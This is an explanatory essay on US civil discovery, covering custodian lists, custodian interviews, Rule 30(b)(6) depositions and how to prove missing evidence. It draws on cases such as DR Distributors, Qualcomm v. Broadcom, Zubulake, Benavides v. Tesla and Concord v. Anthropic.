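The parties can settle some of this before anyone sends a formal question. Rule 26(f) requires them to confer early in the case and draw up a discovery plan, and since 2006 it has required them to discuss electronic records. A party can deliver its document requests before they confer, starting about three weeks after the complaint is served. The Sedona Conference recommends this because the other side can then say which searches it is willing to make, and the requesting party can revise its requests. Several federal courts, including those in Colorado and the Northern District of California, publish checklists for the discussion. But nobody speaks under oath when the parties confer, and the lawyers who attend may know little about their clients' systems.

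The federal court in Delaware, which hears many patent cases, goes further by telling each side what to disclose at the start. Its Default Standard for Discovery applies to electronic records unless the parties agree otherwise. According to Delaware Litigation's *District of Delaware Revises Default Standard for Discovery of Electronically Stored Information* (2012), each party must name the ten custodians most likely to have discoverable information, ranked from most to least likely. A custodian is a person whose files, email or devices may hold relevant documents. The party must also rank the data sources that belong to no one person, such as company databases and shared sites. Finally, it must give notice of electronic records that are not reasonably accessible, of discovery from outsiders, and of material that raises privacy concerns or may have to come from abroad.

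The blog IP/DE (2024) quotes the same requirement of ten custodians. Young Conaway's *District of Delaware Local Rules* includes the Default Standard alongside court rules that took effect on September 1, 2026. Judges often write the standard into a case's scheduling order, and according to IP/DE, the parties must then show good cause to change any of it.

This is better for a requesting party than initial disclosures, because the ten custodians must be the people most likely to have discoverable information, whether or not it helps the side that names them. However, the law firm Morris James notes that under the standard, the requesting party may add no more than ten search terms after the producing party discloses its own. The terms must be focused, and they apply only to the listed custodians' files and the listed data sources. Ten terms are plenty for a party that knows the names the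 other side's staff use. The imaginary physician could search for "TPH" and "Project Heron", but only after asking for those names.

### When the list names the wrong people

The party that draws up the list of custodians may get it wrong or keep it short. In one Delaware dispute that IP/DE describes, a party named only two custodians, saying they had most of the relevant documents and that anyone else's would be duplicates. That may have been true, but the other side couldn't check without seeing the files the party proposed not to search.

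*DataCore v. Scale Computing* (2023) shows the risk of not challenging such a list. DataCore, which was suing over a patent, named nine custodians in October 2022, including six inventors of the patent. Only two of those six ranked high on the list. More than a year later, Scale complained that DataCore had produced no electronic records from most of the nine, and asked the court to change the schedule. Judge Sherry Fallon refused in an order available from U.S. Courts. She noted that DataCore had stated what subject each person was likely to know about, and that nothing in the record showed Scale had challenged the list after receiving it.

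IP/DE uses the case to distinguish a list of custodians from the list of witnesses that Rule 26 requires. A person can know a lot about a dispute but have few documents about it. An inventor may be the best witness on how an invention works, while a product manager has the emails about copying and sales. A party that receives a list of custodians should ask right away what each person is likely to have, who did the day-to-day work, who kept the shared files, and why those people are missing from the list.

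The requesting party is badly placed to make the first proposal, because an outsider can't name employees it has never heard of or guess their jargon. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) describes a similar problem in lawsuits over AI systems, where a party can't justify its request for access without information that the other side holds. Delaware sensibly leaves the first proposal to the side that has the files, but the proposal will reflect that side's own view of the case. If Fisons had ranked ten custodians in 1986 while insisting that only the Somophyllin files mattered, it might well have left out the manager with the Intal files. To question the proposal, the requesting party needs the kind of information sought by the interrogatories in the table.

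### What the other side's lawyers ask their own client

A company's lawyers can't name the right custodians or data sources until they know who has what. They find out through custodian interviews, in which they question the company's employees about their records. The requesting party doesn't attend and normally can't see the notes, which are usually confidential. It benefits only from what the lawyers disclose or agree to afterward: a better list of custodians, a more accurate interrogatory answer, or a search that covers the right accounts. The National Law Review notes that interviews can give lawyers the information they need to negotiate the scope of discovery, so a bad interview also hurts the requesting party.

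In a good interview, the lawyer first asks about the person's part in the events, in order if possible, including who did what, when and why. The lawyer then asks about every place where the person might have left a record. Arnold & Porter's *Custodian Interviews First Line of Defense in Modern eDiscovery* (2025) includes among these places personal phones and email accounts used for business, and apps or cloud storage that the company never approved. It recommends comparing the IT department's description of its systems with what each person does. For example, IT may believe that all email is on a central server when an employee has an archive on one laptop and more files on a USB drive. Having the person share their screen can jog their memory and confirm that a particular document exists.

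The lawyer also needs to know where each system stores its messages and whether anything erases them. In a free questionnaire published in 2011, The Sedona Conference told lawyers to ask which email systems the client had used and when, and whether the messages were on the user's hard drive, a company server or an outside provider's server. It also told them to ask whether the servers periodically overwrote or deleted email.

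One interview with a custodian is often not enough. The law firm Troutman recommends a second shortly before the custodian testifies, because it can reveal gaps in the earlier document collection while the party still has time to fill them.

### Four hard drives

The best-known failure to do this is *DR Distributors, LLC v. 21 Century Smoking, Inc.* (2021), decided by Judge Iain Johnston of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois. Brent Duke's company, 21 Century Smoking, sold electronic cigarettes. DR Distributors, which owned the trademark "21st Century Smoke", sued Duke and the company in 2012. A central question was how DR's trademark had ended up in a metatag, a keyword in the code of a web page, on Duke's site. DR suspected that it was put there by Duke or Kirti Saraswat, a consultant he had hired to attract more visitors from search engines. Duke and Saraswat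 communicated through Yahoo email and Yahoo chat, and Duke also used GoDaddy email for the business. These services stored messages online, not on his computers.

In late 2012, Duke showed his lead lawyer, Thomas Leavens, how he opened his accounts online, so Leavens knew that Duke used Yahoo email, Yahoo chat and GoDaddy for business. But in the initial disclosures he signed, Leavens told DR that the electronic records "reside on three or four computers" at an address in Chicago. Duke had reviewed that sentence and left it in.

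Johnston raised electronic records at his first hearing, in May 2014. He asked whether the lawyers had issued litigation holds, which are instructions to preserve evidence, and whether they had identified custodians. He then ordered the parties to hold another Rule 26(f) conference to discuss the subject in detail. Two weeks later, Leavens's associate Heather Liberman, who was in her third year of practice, met with Duke. Leavens had given her no instructions about electronic records. She noted the Yahoo and GoDaddy email accounts but didn't learn from the conversation that Duke used Yahoo chat. Duke told her that the company's electronic information was on four computers. Johnston found no evidence that any of the lawyers ever asked Duke whether all his email was on those computers.

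In December 2014 the lawyers hired a vendor, 4Discovery, to copy the four hard drives and search the copies. They didn't tell it about the web accounts or ask it to interview Duke. Its owner, Chad Gough, later testified that if he had known about the Yahoo email he would have asked about messages stored online. The search yielded about 47,000 pages, and the lawyers later argued that this volume made it reasonable to assume the production was complete. But the number of pages from four computers doesn't show what is stored elsewhere, and Johnston rejected the argument.

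DR noticed that the production contained no Yahoo emails or chats between Duke and Saraswat. In June 2015 it obtained an order for their communications. Travis Life, the associate who had replaced Liberman, asked Duke about them. Duke said he had none, though he had never searched his Yahoo chats. The next day Life told DR that Duke had none, without checking.

The lawyers didn't realize until the spring of 2018 that nobody had searched the Yahoo account. They learned the same about GoDaddy in May 2019, when Duke told them. JD Supra's *Court Orders Spoliation Sanctions* reports 38,000 uncollected emails in the two accounts. New lawyers conducted the first custodian interview in August 2019, four years after fact discovery had closed, and found more unsearched sources. By then some of the GoDaddy emails and all but two of the Yahoo chats were permanently lost. None of the earlier lawyers had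 told Duke to turn off automatic deletion. In one of the surviving chats, from September 2010, Saraswat discussed future work on the website, although Duke had sworn that the two had no contact about the site after April of that year.

### When the custodian does the searching

Duke's lawyers also left him to collect his own records without supervision. The owner of a small business knows the files best and charges nothing to search them, but may also have the most to lose from what they contain.

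Duke brought a defamation claim against DR over remarks its representatives allegedly made at a Las Vegas trade show. DR asked for all documents about any instructions to Bill Edmiston, an associate of Duke's who had gone to the show and recorded conversations there. This request easily met the standard of reasonable particularity because it named the person, the event and the subject. Duke had emailed Edmiston beforehand, "Maybe you can record them saying something libelous about me, lol," and Edmiston had agreed. DR didn't get the email until June 2018. By then, both men had denied under oath that Duke gave any such instruction, and the court, relying partly on Edmiston's denial, had refused to let DR argue that Duke had invited the defamation. Johnston later wrote that this ruling may have been wrong.

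Johnston did not conclude that the lawyers had hidden anything on purpose. He thought they had suspected that there was more and had done almost nothing to find out, even after they began to doubt Duke's word. He was less sure of Duke's innocence. DR asked him to end the case in its favor, but he chose narrower penalties:

- Duke and his company had to pay for a proper search, and they could not use information that they had failed to disclose by June 2015.
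- They could no longer dispute that Saraswat had worked for them until the trademark came off the site.
- The jury hearing their counterclaims would learn that they had failed to produce and preserve evidence.
- All but one of the former lawyers had to take eight hours of training on electronic records and certify that they had read the whole order.

Duke also had to pay half of DR's costs in the dispute. Leavens had to pay 40 percent, and Peter Stamatis, who had joined the defense in 2015, had to pay 10 percent. According to Joe Ludlow, the costs totaled $2,526,744.76, so Leavens's share would be about $1 million.

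According to *Don't Be Snakebit* (Barbour, 2021), Johnston held that the "reasonable inquiry" required by Rule 26(g) means a proper custodian interview. The lawyer must at least identify the relevant people and the types and locations of electronic records, which may require cross-examining the client. The text of the rule doesn't mention custodian interviews, and other judges are free to disagree with a district court. Johnston also said that a different judge might have chosen different sanctions. Still, a lawyer who skips the interview would now have to explain why this case, which led to very expensive sanctions, shouldn't apply.

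The ruling gave DR no way to check whether an interview had happened at the time. DR had only the statement about three or four computers. DR could have used an interrogatory to ask Duke to list every account he had used for business since 2009, where its messages were stored, and whether anyone had searched it. He might have lied, as he did when he testified that he had created two websites when he had created about fifty. But Leavens knew about the Yahoo and GoDaddy accounts, and Liberman had the email accounts in her notes. To help Duke answer, they would have had to write down where those accounts kept their messages, which they had never asked him.

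## What can depositions reveal about an organization's records?

A witness at a deposition has a few seconds to answer a question, whereas a company's lawyers have 30 days to word an answer to an interrogatory. The lawyer asking the questions can also follow up at once. If the witness says that staff reviewed safety reports informally, the lawyer can ask who did it, where they wrote it down and what happened to the notes. The company's lawyer may object, but judges strongly disapprove of lawyers telling a witness not to answer.

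Witnesses also mention records that nobody asked about. An employee who can't remember when the company first discussed theophylline may offer to check the safety committee's minutes. The other side, which may not have known the committee existed, can then ask for the minutes by name. Witnesses lie and forget under oath, as Duke did, but most find it easier to be candid about where they file things than about who was at fault.

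### Three signed statements

In January 1953 Richard Hauger, a brakeman for the Grand Trunk Western railroad, was riding an engine in a freight yard when it struck a flatcar owned by the Rock Island railroad. He was crushed between the two and sued both companies. His lawyer, Robert Rooney, deposed eleven Rock Island employees. Rooney swore that the witnesses had denied giving signed statements about the accident, but a Rock Island lawyer swore that seven of them had not denied it (Schnackenberg, 1954, *Hauger v. Chicago, Rock Island & Pacific Railroad Company*).

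Grand Trunk's lawyer then cross-examined the witnesses, using statements that Rock Island had given to Grand Trunk but not to Hauger. Three admitted that they had given Rock Island written accounts that differed from the testimony they had just given Rooney.

Rooney asked for the statements of all eleven, and the trial judge ordered Rock Island to produce them. It handed over the three that had come out, said it had none from two of the men, and refused to hand over the other six. The judge fined it $200 for criminal contempt, but the Seventh Circuit reversed. Rule 34 still required good cause at the time, and knowing that the statements existed didn't meet that requirement. According to Schnackenberg, Hauger was arguing that because three of the nine witnesses had lied, the other six must have too. If the court presumed anything, he wrote, it would presume "veracity rather than perjury".

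This overlooks that the three statements can be evidence about the other six without being proof. All three contradicted the testimony of the witnesses who gave them, which makes it more likely that some of the other six did too. How much more likely depends on how the three were found. If Grand Trunk had all nine and used only those that helped it, the other six may have matched the testimony. Hauger replied that Grand Trunk's interests differed from his, so its lawyer could have passed over contradictions that mattered only to him.

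The court also found nothing in the record to show that anyone had asked the six men what their statements said. A lawyer who hears of a document at a deposition should ask at once who wrote it, what it says and who has a copy, because those answers may be the best grounds for demanding it. The 1970 amendments removed the good-cause requirement for ordinary documents, so Hauger would not have to meet it today to get a repair log or a list of cars. Witness statements that a party collects for a lawsuit remain harder to get, because Rule 26 generally protects them unless the other side shows a substantial need.

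### The company as a witness

Hauger at least knew which employees to question. Before 1970, a party suing a large company had to choose an officer or manager and hope that this person knew the answer. The advisory committee called the usual result "bandying", in which one officer after another "disclaims knowledge of facts that are clearly known to persons in the organization". The committee thought companies suffered too, because opponents who didn't know whom to ask questioned far too many people. *Advantageous to Both Sides* (2017), a submission from Lawyers for Civil Justice, a coalition of corporations and defense lawyers, quotes the committee on both points.

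Rule 30(b)(6), added that year, lets the requesting party depose the organization itself. The party sends a notice that describes the topics with reasonable particularity, and the organization chooses one or more people to testify for it. The New York State Bar Association's *Report on Rule 30(b)(6)* (2004) points out that the witness need not be the person who knows most, or even have first-hand knowledge. But the witness must testify to whatever is "known or reasonably available to the organization", so the organization has to gather the facts and teach them to the witness. The witness can't simply reply that a colleague handled a listed topic.

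An organization's duty to gather facts for a deposition can extend beyond what its current employees know. In *Kelly v. Provident Life, et al* (Skomal, 2011), an insurer argued that it probably had no current employee who knew enough about its claims practices in the 1990s. Magistrate Judge Bernard Skomal ordered it to produce a witness anyway, and to prepare that person from files, earlier testimony, former employees and any other source it could reasonably use. He also rejected the insurer's argument that the documents it had already produced could replace a witness. A witness, unlike a document, can be cross-examined and can explain what the company understood the document to mean.

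The rule also lets a party use fewer depositions. Webber (2017), in *Taking Effective 30(b)(6) Depositions in Wage & Hour Cases*, notes that one notice counts as one deposition, however many topics it lists or witnesses the company sends, and that each witness can be questioned for up to seven hours. Most courts let the lawyer ask about unlisted topics, but the witness then answers only as an individual, and the company has no duty to prepare them for those questions.

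### Twenty-one emails

Broadcom used this rule twice against Qualcomm and got false answers both times. Qualcomm had sued it in October 2005, alleging that Broadcom's products infringed two patents by following the H.264 video standard. An industry group, the Joint Video Team, had published that standard in May 2003. Companies that took part in the group's work had to identify patents the standard might need and license them free or on reasonable terms. Qualcomm had no case if it had participated in 2002 or early 2003 without disclosing its patents.

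*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendant's Motion for Sanctions* (2008), by Magistrate Judge Barbara Major of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California, describes Broadcom's attempts to learn whether Qualcomm had taken part in the group that set the H.264 standard. Broadcom requested all documents on Qualcomm's participation, and Qualcomm promised to produce whatever it could find "after a reasonable search". Broadcom also sent a Rule 30(b)(6) notice about attendance at the group's meetings. Qualcomm chose Christine Irvine as its witness, and she testified in July 2006 that the company had never been involved. Qualcomm had not searched her computer or given her anything to read. When Broadcom produced documents showing that Qualcomm had participated in late 2003, Qualcomm agreed to send a second witness, Scott Ludwin. Qualcomm didn't search his computer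 either, and he testified that the company began participating only in late 2003, after the group had published the standard.

Irvine was a surprising choice because she had received a consultant's report on one of the group's meetings in February 2002 and forwarded it to six colleagues, as Judge Rudi Brewster found in the *Order on Remedy for Finding of Waiver* (2007).

Broadcom had one document that pointed to the truth, a December 2002 list of email addresses for a working group of the Joint Video Team. It included the address of Qualcomm engineer Viji Raveendran. Ludwin did not recognize the list. Raveendran had already testified at her own deposition that she first learned of the Joint Video Team in 2003, from publications.

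The trial began on January 9, 2007. Five days later, a junior Qualcomm lawyer was preparing Raveendran to testify. They searched her laptop for the name of the working group's mailing list and found 21 emails, which Qualcomm's trial team decided not to produce. On January 18, another Qualcomm lawyer told the judge that "there are no emails". When Raveendran took the stand on January 24, Qualcomm's lawyer asked only whether she had "any knowledge of having read" emails from the list. Broadcom's lawyer asked whether she had received any. She said that during her preparation "there were some e-mails pulled out of my e-mail box". Qualcomm handed over the 21 emails at lunch.

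Qualcomm resisted a wider search until Broadcom threatened to go back to the judge. It then agreed to search five witnesses' email for nine terms, including "JVT" and "H.264". By the end of June it had searched the archives of 21 employees and found more than 46,000 documents (over 300,000 pages) that Broadcom had requested but never received. Qualcomm had already produced 1.2 million pages that Major called marginally relevant.

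Brewster declared the patents unenforceable and ordered Qualcomm to pay about $9.3 million in fees and costs. *One More Round* (2008) reports that the appeals court upheld the fee award and the finding that Qualcomm had waived its rights, but told Brewster to narrow the remedy. Major sanctioned six of Qualcomm's outside lawyers in 2008, but declined to impose sanctions after they had a fuller chance to defend themselves. *Court Declines to Impose Sanctions Against Qualcomm Attorneys* reports that she later attributed the failure to "significant mistakes, oversights, and miscommunication" by outside lawyers and Qualcomm employees.

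Raveendran did not tell the whole truth in January either. At trial she still said that Qualcomm had become involved only "much later" and that her own involvement was one meeting in 2005. Brewster found that the company's records contradicted both statements. Raveendran conceded only that the emails existed, partly because Broadcom asked a different question. In July, it had asked what she remembered about events four years earlier. In January, it asked what she had received, and she had helped to find the emails ten days before. Major wrote that Broadcom had "stumbled into" this testimony. A lawyer can make such testimony more likely by asking every witness what they read and searched to prepare. Witnesses remember recent preparation better than events from years ago, and their answers may reveal a document that the company has found but not produced.

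Broadcom never asked the court to order Qualcomm to produce the documents, and Qualcomm later tried to use this against it. Judge Major asked what a court could have ordered, since Qualcomm had already promised to produce them. Klicpera had been in the same position with Fisons.

### When the witness doesn't know

A company must prepare the witness who testifies for it. Webber quotes an appeals court as saying that if the witness knows nothing relevant, the company's appearance is "no appearance at all". A judge can order a second deposition, make the company pay for it, or bar the company from offering evidence on the topic at trial.

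The New York State Bar Association found that judges usually did much less. Most companies got a second chance, though they sometimes had to pay part of the costs, and one that had wrongly broken off a deposition paid $350. The association warned that its sample was distorted, because published opinions cover only depositions that the parties fought over. Still, the penalties in these opinions would not have pushed a company reading them in 2004 to prepare its witness well.

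Companies worry more about whether they can later contradict the witness. In *United States v. Taylor* (1996), the chemical company Union Carbide faced a pollution claim over a division it had sold years before, and none of its employees knew what the division had done. A magistrate judge told the company to gather what it could from former employees and existing testimony. If its witness still claimed to know nothing about a topic, the company could not offer evidence on that topic at trial without a good explanation.

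Most courts don't go that far. Tinkham and Kappelman's *Navigating the Benefits, Risks, and Limitations of Entity Depositions* explains that the company can usually contradict or explain its witness's testimony at trial, and the jury decides what to believe. It describes two exceptions. A company can't use an affidavit that changes its witness's testimony to avoid summary judgment, which is a ruling against it without a trial. And some courts follow *Taylor* when the witness gave no answer on a topic.

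Barring a company from using evidence it hid is a good remedy when the company needs that evidence for its own case. It doesn't help when the hidden records would damage the company, and neither does the penalty for incomplete initial disclosures. Qualcomm, for example, would gladly have accepted a ban on using Irvine's emails, because they hurt its case.

### Eighty topics and an empty vessel

Lawyers for Civil Justice complained in 2017 that deposition notices with more than 50 topics were commonplace, and cited one with 220. The group said that the rule had no procedure for objecting and that courts disagreed about how a company should do it. Some courts expected the company to seek a protective order before the deposition, while others told it to send its objections, attend the deposition, and argue afterward. The group also said that when nobody left at a company remembered the events,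 the company had to "create" a witness who knew only what was in the same old papers the opposing lawyer could read.

Webber, who represents employees, complains of the opposite problem: some companies send an "empty vessel", a witness who knows nothing relevant beyond what the company's lawyers have told them. The limit of seven hours per witness encourages this. As the New York bar noted, a company that sends four knowledgeable people can face 28 hours of questions, instead of the seven it would face by sending one barely adequate witness.

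Each side's conduct helps explain the other's. A lawyer who expects an unprepared witness lists 80 topics to close every gap, and no company can prepare anyone properly on 80 topics. It's hard to say which abuse is more common, because the coalition picked its examples from disputed cases to support a change in the rule, and Webber was teaching other plaintiffs' lawyers how to win.

The coalition asked for a limit of ten topics, a formal procedure for objections and a right to supplement testimony later. It also wanted to let companies answer in writing when no employee had first-hand knowledge. That last proposal would have removed follow-up questions, which are the main reason to take a deposition.

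The rulemakers adopted none of these. Since December 2020, Rule 30(b)(6) has instead required the two sides to confer in good faith about the topics before or promptly after the requesting party serves the notice, though they don't have to agree. An earlier draft would also have made them discuss who would testify, but the committee dropped this after objections that the choice belonged to the organization.

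Unlike a limit of ten topics, a conversation with the company's lawyer can help the physician learn what terms the company uses. If the physician asks about "safety reviews" and the lawyer replies that nobody at the company uses that term, the physician can describe what they mean and may learn that staff call it "signal assessment". But the lawyer has no duty to suggest a topic that the physician has overlooked.

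### Naming the topics

Under Rule 30(b)(6), the requesting party therefore doesn't have to know which employee has the answer, but it does have to know what to ask about. Some courts demand "painstaking specificity" in the notice, and the company has no duty to prepare a witness on anything the notice leaves out.

Richard Kelly, who accused the insurer Provident of handling his disability claim in bad faith, listed 14 topics in his deposition notice to the company. Several used Provident's own phrases, such as "institutionalizing the scrub" and "net termination ratios", which an outsider could not have invented. By then, Kelly had received at least 9,000 pages from Provident and had learned of some documents from the transcripts of other people's trials. But he needed no inside knowledge to write his first topic, which was Provident's "records retention policies, practices, and procedures"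 from 1991 to 1999.

Every large organization keeps records and eventually discards some, so a party can ask how it stores and discards them before knowing anything else. Similarly, an AI rater could ask an assistant what searches it ran without knowing what they returned. The main obstacle is that some judges refuse to allow deposition topics about how a company stores and searches its records until there is some sign that evidence is missing.

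Suppose the physician in the imaginary theophylline case wants to question the drug company about its records. The notice could read:

A deposition can reveal a company's policies and practices since 2018 for keeping, moving and destroying records about the risks of theophylline. It can also reveal the name, purpose and location of each system, shared drive and paper file that has held records about the risks of any product, and how staff record, label and file reports of side effects from theophylline.

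Audet and Fanady, in *Requests for production*, a practice guide, advise lawyers to ask first what types of records a company keeps, and then about the ones that matter to the case. They also recommend asking how the filing system works in practice, not just how it is supposed to work. The outline below follows that order, and its answers are invented.

| Question | Answer | What the physician can request |
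|---|---|---|
| 1. What did you read to prepare for today, and whom did you speak to? | The retention policy, and a list of systems from the IT manager | Each version of the policy since 2018, and the list |
| 2. What records do staff create when someone reports a side effect? | A call note, a case file and sometimes a letter to the patient's doctor | Call notes and letters about patients who took theophylline |
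| 3. How do they file each of these? | Case files by product, call notes by date | Nothing new, but a search of the product's files would miss the call notes |
| 4. Which other departments keep their own copies or collections? | Marketing has a "rival file" on each competing ingredient | The rival file on theophylline |
| 5. Who adds to that file, and who receives it? | A medical writer, who sends it to four sales managers | The writer's messages to those managers about theophylline |
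| 6. How long does the policy say to keep each type of record? | Ten years for case files, two for call notes | Nothing yet |
| 7. When have staff departed from the policy? | In 2021 the legal department stopped the deletion of call notes because of another lawsuit | The call notes that survived, from 2019 on |
| 8. What happens to the files of people who leave? | IT archives their laptops, including that of a safety physician who left in 2022 | Documents about theophylline on that laptop |
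| 9. Where did the company find these three documents, which it has already disclosed? | Two in the safety database, one in the safety committee's folder | The committee's minutes about theophylline |
| 10. Who could answer the questions that you couldn't? | A retired records manager, who kept an index of the warehouse | The index |

In the Fisons case, the fourth question could have led to the Intal files. The answer to the sixth suggests that the older call notes are gone, and the physician has to ask about exceptions to learn otherwise. An interrogatory could cover any of these subjects, but the physician needed the answer to the fourth question to write the fifth.

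Audet and Fanady suggest addressing such a notice to the company's "records custodian", defined as the person or people who know most about its record-keeping. The company doesn't have to send that person. Tinkham and Kappelman warn that many corporate witnesses can't answer detailed questions about electronic storage, no matter how demanding the notice is. When a witness gets stuck, Webber recommends asking who would know and, if the point is narrow, whether the witness could call that person during a break.

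### Before or after the documents arrive

A deposition about records is most useful before the physician drafts any document requests, because it mainly provides names to put in them. Waiting also risks asking about automatic deletion only after the system has deleted the messages, as happened to most of Duke's chats.

But a lawyer who has no documents yet can't easily challenge the witness. In an earlier phase of his case, Kelly questioned a Rule 30(b)(6) witness, John Kos, about how Provident trained its claims staff. Kos admitted he had not asked anyone about training manuals while preparing. Provident had not yet produced its training documents, so Kelly had none to show him. Kelly also could not ask Laura Parker, an employee, about an "objectification session" she had been due to attend, because he did not get the document mentioning it until later.

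Skomal let Kelly depose the company again, mainly because earlier rulings had postponed discovery on those claims. Another party may not get a second chance. Webber reports that courts disagree about whether a party needs the judge's permission to serve a second Rule 30(b)(6) notice on new topics, and according to Tinkham and Kappelman, some courts allow only one such deposition per organization. A physician who uses that deposition to ask about filing systems may have to fight for another to ask what the company knew.

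The physician can reduce this risk by getting the company to agree in writing beforehand that the first deposition will cover only records and that a second will follow. Tinkham and Kappelman suggest the cheaper method of asking the company's lawyers by letter how they find and collect documents, and later having a witness confirm the main points under oath. That leaves most of the deposition for the substance of the case, but the lawyers will word their reply as carefully as an interrogatory answer.

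## How can a party show that something is missing?

Suppose the drug company in the imaginary theophylline case has produced 40,000 pages, and its lawyers say that nothing else exists. The physician suspects otherwise but can't search the company's files. A judge will want more than suspicion, so the physician needs evidence about documents that only the company has seen.

### Traces in the production

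Business records refer to one another, so a missing one often leaves a trace. An email and its attachment are separate files, and the data that lawyers exchange with them normally record which belongs to which. If the physician receives a slide deck that the data link to an email, but doesn't receive the email, then the email is missing. A reply usually quotes the message it answers. Regular reports have dates, so a gap in the series is easy to notice. Someone who appears in hundreds of colleagues' emails should have a mailbox too. DR Distributors used this kind of evidence against Duke when it noticed that he had produced no chats with his web consultant. Broadcom's best clue was a Qualcomm engineer's address on an old mailing list.

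Most of these traces also have innocent explanations. For example, a company may withhold an email to its lawyers as privileged, although Rule 26 then requires it to describe what it withheld. The examples below are invented.

| What the physician notices | Innocent explanation | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| A slide deck without the email it came with | The email is privileged | The email, or its entry in the company's list of privileged documents |
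| Weekly safety summaries that stop for seven weeks in 2020 | Nobody wrote any | The missing issues, or a sworn statement that there were none |
| A marketing manager who received 300 of the emails but produced none | Software removed her copies as duplicates | A list of the mailboxes that the company searched |
| A reply that quotes a message missing from the production | The sender's account erased it after 90 days | A search for the message in the recipients' accounts |
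| A letter from the company in a hospital's files, but not in the company's production | The company discarded its copy years ago | Every other letter on the subject from the same sender |

The marketing manager's missing emails are weak evidence, because a careful company that removes duplicates would often get the same result. The hospital's letter is much stronger evidence, because it proves that the company once had a document the physician had asked for, and its sender and date can guide a search for others.

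### A plaintiff who had kept her own emails

Laura Zubulake had this stronger kind of evidence. She was a senior salesperson at the bank UBS until it fired her in October 2001, two months after she filed a sex discrimination charge with a federal agency. When she sued, she asked for all documents concerning any communication between UBS employees about her. UBS produced about 350 pages, about 100 of them emails. It later agreed to produce emails from five people she named, but sent nothing more and insisted its first production was complete.

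Zubulake had produced about 450 pages of email herself, as Judge Shira Scheindlin recounts in *Opinion and Order* (2003). One message suggested firing her "ASAP" after she filed the charge, partly so that she would miss her year-end bonus. Her copies proved that UBS employees had written many relevant emails that UBS had not produced. But she couldn't tell from them whether the other emails still existed, so a magistrate judge ordered UBS to provide a witness to testify about how it kept email.

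The witness, Christopher Behny, managed the bank's messaging systems. He testified that UBS backed up its email daily, weekly and monthly, and kept the monthly tapes for three years. Using an index, he had worked out that the relevant mail was on 94 tapes. UBS also stored every email that certain traders had exchanged with outsiders on unerasable disks, which it could search easily. It had never searched the tapes, and it estimated that restoring them would cost about $175,000, not counting its lawyers' time.

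Scheindlin had UBS start with five tapes that Zubulake chose. They held 6,203 different emails, according to a later opinion in *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg LLC*. A search for "Laura", "Zubulake" or "LZ" found 1,541 messages, including duplicates, and UBS accepted that about 600 of those fell within her request. Other emails could not be recovered. In *Zubulake V* (2004), the court found that UBS had not done enough to preserve and produce its records. It ordered an adverse inference instruction, which allows jurors to assume that the deleted emails would have hurt UBS. It also ordered UBS to pay for the motion and for any depositions that its late production made necessary.

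Few plaintiffs begin with 450 pages of the other side's email. Zubulake had them because she had worked for the company she sued. A patient or a car buyer usually has nothing comparable.

### A computer in police storage

On April 25, 2019, a Tesla Model S using the company's Autopilot system drove off the end of a road in Key Largo, Florida. It killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The driver, George McGee, had been reaching for a dropped phone. Angulo and the Benavides family sued Tesla. They wanted the "collision snapshot", a file of what the car's cameras and sensors had recorded. Tesla said it didn't have the file.

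By 2024 the plaintiffs were preparing for trial without the crash data. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that the plaintiffs' lawyers retrieved the car's Autopilot computer that summer from the Florida Highway Patrol, which had kept it since the crash. Tesla proposed turning the computer on to see what it held. Alan Moore, a forensic engineer for the plaintiffs, warned that this could start automatic processes that might put the file at risk. The plaintiffs instead gave a copy of the computer's contents to a hacker known online as greentheonly. Within minutes he found key data that the car had marked for deletion and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot moments after the crash.

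The confirmation was better evidence of a gap in Tesla's production than the data the hacker recovered from the car, because with that data alone, Tesla could have replied that it had never received a copy. Moore told the jury that "within minutes of this crash Tesla had all of this data", according to Electrek (2025).

It was much harder to establish why Tesla hadn't produced the file. A manager on the Autopilot team testified that someone had probably deleted the copy in the company's central database, but Tesla later said in court that the data had been on its servers all along. Its lawyer, Joel Smith, called the company "clumsy" and said it had no reason to hide a recording that showed McGee had time to react. Judge Beth Bloom did not find enough evidence that Tesla's failure was intentional, but ordered it to repay what the plaintiffs had spent retrieving the data.

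In August 2025 the jury held Tesla 33 percent responsible and ordered it to pay $243 million. Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026 (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla's appeal is pending, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), and the Chamber filed a brief supporting Tesla in July.

The family was lucky that the police kept a second computer with traces of the file. Such a computer may not help the next family, because Tesla has been tightening access to crash data, and greentheonly says he couldn't recover the same file from a car that crashed today.

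### What came out in someone else's lawsuit

A party can also learn about missing evidence from another case against the same opponent. In October 2023, Concord Music Group and other music publishers sued the AI company Anthropic for using their song lyrics to train its model, Claude. According to Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs' Motion for Leave to File Second Amended Complaint* (2025), the publishers sent an interrogatory in March 2024 asking for the origin and contents of every training dataset. They also requested all documents about training on copyrighted material. Anthropic agreed to produce documents about training on song lyrics. It answered the interrogatory and amended its answer twice that year, but never mentioned BitTorrent, a file-sharing system.

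In July 2025, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a separate suit by book authors, Judge William Alsup found that Anthropic had used BitTorrent to copy about seven million files from two libraries of pirated books, LibGen and Pirate Library Mirror. The publishers then consulted outside sources on what LibGen contained and found songbooks with their lyrics. Less than a month after Alsup's order, they asked Judge Eumi Lee to let them add claims about the downloads to their suit, although the deadline for doing so had passed in December 2024.

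Anthropic (2025) replied that the publishers had waited too long. It said they had known about the authors' case and had told the court that their own case involved "different sources of data". They had also revised their complaint in April 2025 without mentioning pirated books. The publishers answered that the authors' complaint hadn't mentioned BitTorrent either, and that Anthropic had kept it from them.

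In September 2025 a magistrate judge ordered Anthropic to give the music publishers the text and metadata of both datasets, along with the uncensored briefs from the authors' case (PayAuthors, *Magistrate judge orders Anthropic to give music publishers the text and metadata*, 2026). But in October Judge Lee refused to let them add the BitTorrent claims. Her written order gives no reasons (PayAuthors, *Judge denies music publishers' request to add BitTorrent claims*, 2026), though reporters heard them at the hearing. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Dodges Music Publishers' Piracy Claim in AI Suit* (2025) quotes her as saying that "the door had been open" for the publishers to ask about BitTorrent earlier, and Miller's *Anthropic won't face US claims over shadow libraries from music publishers* (2025) quotes her as saying, "I don't see any diligence".

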